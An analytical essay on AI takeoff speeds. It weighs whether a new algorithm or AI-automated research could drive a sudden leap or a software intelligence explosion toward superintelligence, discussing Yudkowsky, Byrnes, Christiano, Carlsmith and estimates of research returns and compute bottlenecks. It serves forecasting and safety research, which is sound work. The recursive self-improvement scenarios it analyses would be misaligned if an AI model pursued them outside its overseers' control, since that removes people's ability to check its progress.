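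Capability accelerated in 2024, during the plateau in loss, and loss began to fall faster in 2026. A laboratory can speed up through reinforcement learning, pretraining, or both, and neither the index nor the loss alone shows which. Lorica notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. This is an advantage, but only for measuring the progress of base models, which companies don't sell.

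GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o suggests that loss still matters, despite Kaplan's examples. A better base model may also make reinforcement learning more effective, as Raschka describes. The abilities of OpenAI's 2026 models probably reflect both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so even an exact compute multiplier for their pretraining would leave much of the progress unexplained.

### A step or a steeper trend?

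The 2024 acceleration included both a one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In a newer version of the index, ordinary models gain 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The record among reasoning models rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, or about 13 points a year. A single good release can't easily explain a year of faster gains, but progress could still slow once companies can no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning as quickly.

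It is too early to classify the 2026 change in the same way, because OpenAI's series covers only about nine months after the bend. The change is a step spread over several releases if gw is right, or a lasting steepening if better methods are now arriving faster. These two explanations lead to forecasts that differ enough to tell them apart fairly soon. Starting from a model at 0.76, OpenAI would reach about 0.60 within a year if the recent rate continued, but only 0.74 if it returned to the old rate. A rate in between would fit either explanation.

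The best evidence that efficiency, rather than compute, has driven recent progress is Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations. Adding compute alone could hardly have produced such large gains within that limit. But the disclosure covers a year of models and doesn't give compute figures for individual ones. The gains could have come from one big discovery or dozens of small ones, so the disclosure is much stronger evidence of rapid progress in efficiency than of a sudden jump.

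## Could one undiscovered algorithm outdo today's methods by a large factor?

Nearly all the gains measured so far came within one approach, in which a large network learns to predict human text and then practises on tasks. Some researchers expect a different kind of learning algorithm to beat that approach by a factor of thousands. Their main evidence is the human brain, which learns from far fewer words than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. The brain suggests that a better method is possible, but estimates of the potential gain range from almost none to more than ten-thousandfold. Even a much better method could arrive gradually.

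### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, because some neutrons were released after a delay. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Near such a threshold, a tiny improvement can determine whether a process dies out or explodes. Yudkowsky doesn't treat the reactor as evidence that AI would behave the same way.

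Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better neural algorithms. He argues that if size alone had been enough, the change would have taken much less time, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly. So a very large gain in ability did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

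The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better algorithms had only let early humans do the same thinking with less tissue, natural selection would have favoured smaller brains. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made extra tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI could likewise make large gains by using existing computers.

He concedes that this evidence contains almost no numbers. It suggests that the returns on intelligence didn't collapse, but doesn't show how large they were. It is also little help in estimating how quickly engineers could find a comparable improvement, since the hominid one took about five million years.

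### Byrnes's brain in a box

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence but that an algorithm like the one in the human cortex will. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as essentially one general learning algorithm. People with the same basic brain design took up farming, then science, then rocketry. An AI with a comparable algorithm could learn a new trade without engineers training it for that trade.

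Byrnes makes three guesses about such an algorithm:

- It could reach human level with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A single gaming graphics card could run the training, though it might take many months.
- Once it did anything impressive, people would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions.
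- That last stretch would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because the hard part comes earlier. Language models became useful quickly by imitating people, but he thinks imitation can't take them beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. It would look useless for most of its development, and by the time it could match people, little would prevent it from passing them. According to Byrnes's sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, it could also keep learning by itself in an open-ended way. His argument doesn't depend on AI improving its own design. That could shorten the process, but he thinks the decisive jump would already have happened.

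*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, proposes one candidate for such a method: training enormously oversized networks on small, varied and strictly filtered datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. According to the essay, such a network would perform poorly until near the end of training. A laboratory that screens ideas with short, inexpensive tests would probably reject the method. It is still only a proposal, but it shows how researchers could overlook a very good method for years.

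The claim that imitation limits AI to what humans already know has held up less well. In 2026 OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, whose answers it could not have copied. A better algorithm may still exist, but AI may not need one to go beyond human knowledge, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

### How much room does the brain suggest?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most careful estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, giving most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. On those estimates, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is plausibly enough. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software.

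If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 20 (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds). A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 160 times as many, though most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level.

The gap in energy is much wider. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. A run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100 chips would use about 70 million kilowatt-hours, or 20,000 times more, assuming 40% of peak speed and 1,000 watts per chip with cooling. A better algorithm could close only part of this gap, because the brain may also use less energy per operation. The table splits the factor of 20,000 into the part due to the algorithm and the part due to energy per operation.

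| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total by age 20 (FLOP) | Training run uses more operations by | Chips use more energy per operation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 16,000 | 1.25 |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 160 | 125 |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 12,500 |

Only the third column shows the room for a better algorithm, and it varies ten-thousandfold within the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP implies a brain speed of about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of that range. Carlsmith gives a probability below 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second. If it does take that much, the brain does thousands of times more computation than the training run.

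Even a 160-fold gain in efficiency might not make AI much more capable. Each tenfold increase in compute has added about 11 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, so 160 times more compute would add about 24, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A factor of 16,000 would add about 46 points, or three and a half years of progress at the recent pace. These figures assume that extra compute would help the new method as much as it helps language models. Byrnes expects the new method's capability to rise with compute along a completely different curve, and much of his conclusion depends on that.

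The most striking gap between people and AI models is in data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as much data as a person.

A method that needs less data may still need as much compute. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 3 × 10^15 operations for each word it takes in by the age of 20. The 10^26 FLOP run does about 5 × 10^12 for each token, or about 600 times fewer. A method that learned from as little text as a child does might need far more computation per word, for example to replay past experience or imagine what would happen next.

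Physics limits the efficiency of hardware, but no similar limit is known for algorithms. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 20-watt device can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith uses such limits to put an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. Under the assumptions above, an H100 uses about 2.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation, nearly a billion times the minimum for one bit. The possible improvement is smaller than that, because a conventional chip erases many bits in each operation. But nobody has worked out the smallest number of operations needed to learn to do research or run a company. The brain shows what is possible with one design, and a better design might need far fewer operations.

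### Is the comparison fair?

Patel argues that the genome is too small to store a pretrained brain, in reply to the common objection that evolution has already done the brain's pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied good settings for learning, such as what counts as a reward, but not a brain full of trained connections. This answers the objection well, but the settings can still be very hard to discover even if they are short. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce them.

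Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that this sensory data might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to a factor of between 200 and 2,000. But people who are born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so most of that data can't be essential.

Perhaps brains need less data simply because they are large. They have around 100 trillion connections, and bigger networks do learn more from each token. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how much this could explain:

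L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a developer splits compute optimally between the two, the parameter term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term, so the data term could be 1.8 times as large without raising the loss. That reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about 9, close to Patel's figure of 10.

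Developers now train some models on up to 100 times more text than the best split requires. For those models, the formula gives a saving of about 140-fold. That still leaves most of the 100,000-fold gap unexplained, although nobody has tested the formula anywhere near the size of a brain.

Language models and brains also learn different things. A language model learns dozens of languages and the basics of most professions, which no person does, and it uses much of its training text to learn facts that it has to see many times. The brain devotes much of its effort to seeing and moving. So the raw ratios overstate how inefficient language models are at learning what they learn.

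Patel's best point is that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, even after the model has finished pretraining. A trained model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its instructions, but it doesn't retain what it learned. The brain evidently does something that current methods don't, but it is unclear whether copying it would save any compute.

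### Christiano's case for a gradual rise

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so a slightly worse version of human-level AI should come first. That version would already be valuable enough to transform the economy. It would attract money and researchers, who would find most of the remaining improvements before anyone could make a single huge leap.

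This view is often called "slow takeoff", but the growth it predicts is still fast. One common version predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which would already be extraordinary.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, applied the argument to Byrnes's scenario in a comment on the post. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would be inefficient, and people would use large clusters and combine the algorithm with language models or train it partly by imitation to get results sooner. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use far more hardware to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. An algorithm with a simple core may also take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could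 explain most of what matters in a modern language model, but those methods took years to work out. Chess and Go programs likewise took many years to pass through the human range.

Byrnes anticipates some of this by asking what would hold the new method back. More copies, faster chips and bigger networks are all easy to add. For progress to be gradual, the AI must lack something else that it can do impressive work without, but whose absence keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits. Greenblatt's answer is efficiency itself, because the first version to match top experts might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while.

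In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes asks whether researchers have historically come close to the best a method can do quickly, or only after thousands of person-years. He thinks language models support the view that it happens quickly, because he sees less than a tenfold improvement in the core learning method since 2018.

The nanoGPT speedrun partly supports both sides. Its 31-fold speed-up came from many small improvements, as Greenblatt would expect. But at METR's rough figure of 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, the whole speed-up would have taken about 5,500 hours, or three person-years. Many small improvements can be made quickly when each experiment takes only minutes. Byrnes could therefore be wrong about how near the first version would be to its limit and still be right about the short delay, provided that training a brain-like system takes as little compute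 as he thinks.

### How often do technologies jump?

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology. It measured each leap by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once, and counted 10 to 100 years as moderate and 100 or more as large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one moderate or large leap and 15 had a large one. In total, 63 events caused these leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) singles out ten that were both large and a clear break from the earlier trend.

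Large leaps do happen, but 15 out of 38 is too high a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that already looked like possible leaps.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also works poorly for a field that moves as fast as AI. Byrnes's method would use 5,000 times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that equals about eight years of progress, too few to count as even a moderate jump. At 9% a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for gains that help at any scale, it equals 99 years, almost enough to count as a large one. The survey therefore makes a sudden leap in AI plausible but doesn't give a usable probability for one.

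Christiano's side can add that leaps should be rarer where many people are looking for them. Byrnes concedes that they are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he offers counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also says that causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, stayed confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework, so a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time. Byrnes expects language models to contribute to the next algorithm only as ordinary tools, as search engines do. If they help invent it, the leap would be part of a longer acceleration in AI-driven research.

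### The overhang argument

An overhang is hardware that could support far more capability than current methods get out of it. The more compute developers already have when they discover a better method, the larger the immediate step in capability, because they can apply the method at full scale straight away. If they discover it early, when they can afford only small runs, its results improve gradually as they buy more chips.

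Suppose a fully developed version of Byrnes's method needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach human level. The table shows the largest run a developer can afford divided by the compute needed, so a figure above 1 means the developer has more than enough compute to reach human level. The last column assumes the first version is 1,000 times less efficient, as in Greenblatt's example.

| Largest affordable run (FLOP) | Efficient from the start | First version 1,000 times worse |
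|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 10^24 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10^26 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 10^28 | 500,000 | 500 |

With 10^26 FLOP and an efficient method, the developer has 5,000 times more compute than it needs. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would take more than five years to grow that much. The jump could be larger if the method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, as the Transformer's did. Josephson similarly argues that DeepSeek-V3's most useful innovations worked best at scale.

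If the first version is inefficient, the surplus shrinks to 5. Large amounts of hardware can therefore also make progress smoother, because a developer with a big cluster can get useful results from a crude version that would be useless on a small cluster. People would then know about the new method before anyone had made it efficient.

The argument also assumes that the method works at scale on the first attempts. Large networks often have problems that small ones don't, and each failed run takes a lot of time and money. OpenAI seems to have struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining, a method it already knew well. A team with a new kind of algorithm would know much less about what could go wrong. Byrnes answers that training would be cheap enough to repeat many times, which is reasonable for reaching human level but less so for a run thousands of times larger.

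The new method must also run well on existing hardware. Carlsmith's figures assume enough memory and fast enough connections between the parts of a computer, and he warns that these often matter more than raw speed. Chips designed for today's networks might run a brain-like algorithm badly.

Experience could be another bottleneck. A system that needed 20 years of experience would have to acquire it about 500 times faster than a person does to finish in two weeks, roughly the training time Byrnes expects. It could get through text and simulations that fast, but not laboratory experiments or conversations with people.

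Finally, the surplus must be large enough to raise AI's ability beyond the human level. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero that ten times more compute improves a Go program by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player to well beyond the world champion, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times more compute, so a 5,000-fold surplus would be more than enough. For AI that is matching top human experts, however, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, well above the 5,000-fold surplus.

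## Could efficiency gains feed on themselves?

A series of small discoveries, each helping researchers find the next, might lead to superintelligence even though a single discovery may not. If AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers, a better algorithm would let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which would then find the next improvement sooner. If progress kept accelerating this way while the amount of hardware stayed roughly fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

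The process could also slow to a stop, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first and can find each idea only once. Tadepalli says AI developers have already used up some gains, such as those from removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

### When each doubling comes sooner

The outcome depends on the returns parameter, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If doing as much research again as in all of history would make algorithms four times as efficient, r is 2. In symbols,

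A = Q^r

where A is efficiency and Q is all the research done so far, both relative to today. The threshold for an explosion follows in three steps:

1. To double A, researchers must multiply Q by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. On fixed hardware, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, so they do the work twice as fast.
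3. Dividing the work by the speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 1, this factor is 1 and efficiency grows exponentially. With r = 1.2, the factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. With r = 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

The table shows how long it takes to reach a given gain, counted in multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

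| r | Time per doubling, relative to the last | 32-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 | 53 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

With r = 1.2, the times of all the doublings (1 + 0.89 + 0.79 and so on) add up to about 9.2 times the length of the first. Taken literally, the formula makes efficiency infinite at that point. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit must stop the acceleration earlier.

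When r is above 1, progress accelerates, but it can still be slow. If the first doubling took four months, r = 1.2 would bring a 1,000-fold gain in about 25 months. At 11 index points for each factor of ten, a 1,000-fold gain equals roughly two and a half years of recent progress, so the explosion would start out little faster than AI companies' current progress. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, the same gain would take six months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore models the initial speed-up from automation separately, along with the distance to the limits of software.

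That distance matters too. If the only room left were a 160-fold gain, the figure from the middle estimate of the brain's computing speed, efficiency could double only about seven more times. With r = 1.2, the doublings would come about 2.3 times as fast by the end as at the start. Nobody knows the limit, though, and there could be far more room than that. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) mentions an estimate based on the Chinchilla formula, which describes an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that estimate.

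The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast, although some will duplicate each other's work. Economists allow for this by writing the growth rate of efficiency as

g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is the current research effort and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 represents duplication, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, and since r equals λ/β, the threshold is still r = 1. Duplication does slow the explosion, though. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the total rises from 9.2 to about 18.

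### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. OpenAI's staff, one measure of research input, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, r would be ln(3)/ln(2.3), or about 1.3. A tenfold yearly improvement would give 2.8, and the 9% a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for gains that help at any scale would give 0.1. Published rates of algorithmic progress are therefore compatible with either a rapid explosion or none.

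In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research input grew. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for language models and computer vision. An earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used chess programs. Tadepalli collected these results and added one based mainly on the falling cost of running models.

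| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

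Most central values are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from six rows. Both Forethought papers (Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and Houlden) draw heavily on the same 2024 research. Three rows rely on chess or image recognition, where r may differ from its value for language models. All the estimates also cover a period when humans did nearly all the research and hardware was growing quickly.

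Different assumptions can also change the answer. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that some of the estimates assume efficiency triples each year. Ho's best guess is a tenfold yearly gain, which would roughly double r. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. Counting experiment compute too raises input growth by about a third, which lowers Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.80.

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth is also an average of four very different rates, including the 9% a year from Gundlach and colleagues. Without that rate, r would be about 1.26. So whether this estimate of r is above or below 1 depends on choices on which reasonable people could differ.

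Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Several of the estimates above, published later, make those assumptions plausible but do not establish them.

### When AI can do only part of the research

In the simple model, AI can do every research task. Tadepalli drops this assumption and shows that an explosion then needs two kinds of progress. Efficiency must improve fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce, and AI must learn the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. If AI learned new tasks without getting more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power would have to cover more and more work.

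To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the human completion times of 96 software and research tasks. This implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. On this measure, the return to research is 3.45, well above the required 1. But this estimate depends on just 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks over one hour lowers the return to about 1.4.

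Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Two other results are more informative. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

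Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
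- the number of points AI gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If researchers became four times as productive between those two models, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

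The 15% threshold is uncertain. If a tenfold rise in compute adds 11 points to the index, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the third quantity is 4.8 instead of 6.5 and the threshold rises to about 21%. On either estimate, the loop is below the threshold so far.

A software feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth on its own could still do so with help from the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps others and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research elsewhere. But this growth would depend on more than software, and new factories and chips would take time to build.

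### Thinking without enough chips to test ideas

The most serious objection is that AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. A million AI researchers could produce a huge number of ideas, but they would have to test them on the same shared chips. How much this matters depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder, choosing better ideas and designing smaller tests. If they are complements, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

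The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table uses the standard formula, with equal weight on researchers and compute, to show how much research output rises when the number of researchers grows but experiment compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
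|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With σ = 0.5, output can at most double, however many researchers there are. A limit like this stops the feedback loop unless efficiency would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which is implausible.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a company shifts strongly towards the cheaper input, computing and labour are probably substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would be easily high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

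They then changed one assumption and measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

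The data can't show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be badly off. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to indicate complements.

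Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. An experiment that once took 1,000 chips might take 500 after a doubling in efficiency. This helps if researchers can learn enough from models of a fixed capability, but not if they must test ideas close to the frontier, because the new algorithm also improves the frontier model. A company that uses a third as much compute for research as for training has enough research compute for a third of a frontier-sized experiment, both before and after the discovery.

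Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from tests a thousandth of the full size, they can run 1,000 times as many. But AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to remove the bottleneck, because a fixed advantage would raise the limit only once. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." AI systems with much better judgement than human researchers might spot those ideas earlier. Tadepalli's model leaves out both this possibility, which would speed up progress, and the need for experiment compute, which would slow it down.

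### Training runs take time

If a large training run takes three months, AI can't produce a new generation every week. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that if each generation takes a fixed time, improvement can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains. In the example with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of four months, the time per doubling would fall to one month after 12 doublings. From then on, several doublings would have to happen within a single three-month run.

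Eth and Davidson answer that efficiency gains can also shorten training runs. After a fourfold gain, a company could train an equally good model in about three weeks, a much better one in three months, or something in between. Using a gain to shorten training leaves less of it for improving capability, so the explosion is slower than the simple formula suggests.

The objection rules out a mathematical singularity, but not very rapid progress. Four generations in a year, each ten times as efficient as the last, would multiply efficiency by 10,000. Some improvements, such as faster ways to run an existing model or better software around it, also need no new training run.

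### Data, and the parts of research that lag behind

Patel and Han found that better data contributed more to past efficiency gains than better recipes. If AI researchers can't produce more good data, faster work on algorithms may not help much. Cunningham and colleagues say that filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, because the web contains only so much good text. They say practice tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to expand, and AI can help write them. Ho suggests that building better practice tasks might be enough to drive an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson argues on Forethought's podcast that a shortage of data would not stop one.

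This reply is strongest for programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer and AI can create practice problems almost without limit. It is much weaker for tasks like running a business or judging a long-term research plan, where useful feedback comes slowly from real-world results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that narrow abilities, including those needed to optimise algorithms, could accelerate before broad ones. The feedback loop requires only those narrow abilities, so efficiency could rise quickly while AI improved slowly at most other work.

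The loop can also stall if AI speeds up only part of AI development. Suppose training has two stages that each account for half the compute, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient. The other stage still takes as much compute as before, so total efficiency only about doubles. Some parts of the process also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

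Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the next bottleneck. At first, a spurt could look exactly like an intelligence explosion. Efficiency gains would feed on themselves for a time and produce a real jump in capability, but they would not carry AI all the way to superintelligence.

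### Does scale dependence inflate r?

Methods whose benefits grow with scale became more valuable as companies bought more compute each year. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly fixed and this source of progress would disappear, so an r estimated from past data could be too high.

Davidson shows how to correct for this. In his made-up example, a company's 2026 algorithms are about 3 times as efficient as its 2025 ones when measured by the usual method on its 2026 run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

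To simulate fixed hardware, the company should instead train a smaller model with its 2026 algorithms, using only the 10^25 FLOP it had in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain is a factor of 2.5. The difference between 3 and 2.5 comes from using the new algorithms in a larger training run.

Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, since companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute hardly changes in that time. Also, a method that a company adopted years ago is in both the old and the new recipe, so its growing advantage doesn't count as new progress.

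However, even a small correction matters when r is close to 1. Reducing the yearly gain from 3 to 2.5 lowers r by a sixth, so an estimate of 1.2 becomes 1.0. Davidson's defence applies to the companies' own measurements, which are mostly secret. Several published estimates of r rely on comparisons over many years, so their bias could be much larger.

There is a further problem that more frequent measurement can't solve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

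capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A further has no effect until the company gets more compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, an explosion on fixed hardware would soon stall, no matter how accurately anyone had measured r.

But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. With fixed compute, they would have good reason to seek methods that get more out of the runs they can do, as many university laboratories do now. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. Forethought concludes that scale dependence can support an argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

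Ho thinks training compute is probably a strong bottleneck. He argues that if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, researchers would already have found them. Even so, he sees about a 15% chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient within a year of AI taking over AI research. That would be about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks on average.

### Faster research and slower effects

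In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan regard AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive at the pace people and organisations change. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the result and open-ended ones.

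This combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim about effects is about how quickly hospitals, courts, schools and companies learn to use AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. That supports the view that effects lag behind capability, but it isn't evidence about r. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for its customers to reorganise, so capability could accelerate inside a few laboratories long before most people noticed.

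The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks affects capability because AI research involves both. A program can measure whether a new method lowers the loss, but choosing which problems to work on takes judgement that is much harder to test. If AI remains weak at open-ended work, human researchers will limit the speed of the loop, as in Tadepalli's model. If it becomes good at both, slow-moving institutions outside the laboratory would do little to prevent an explosion in capability.

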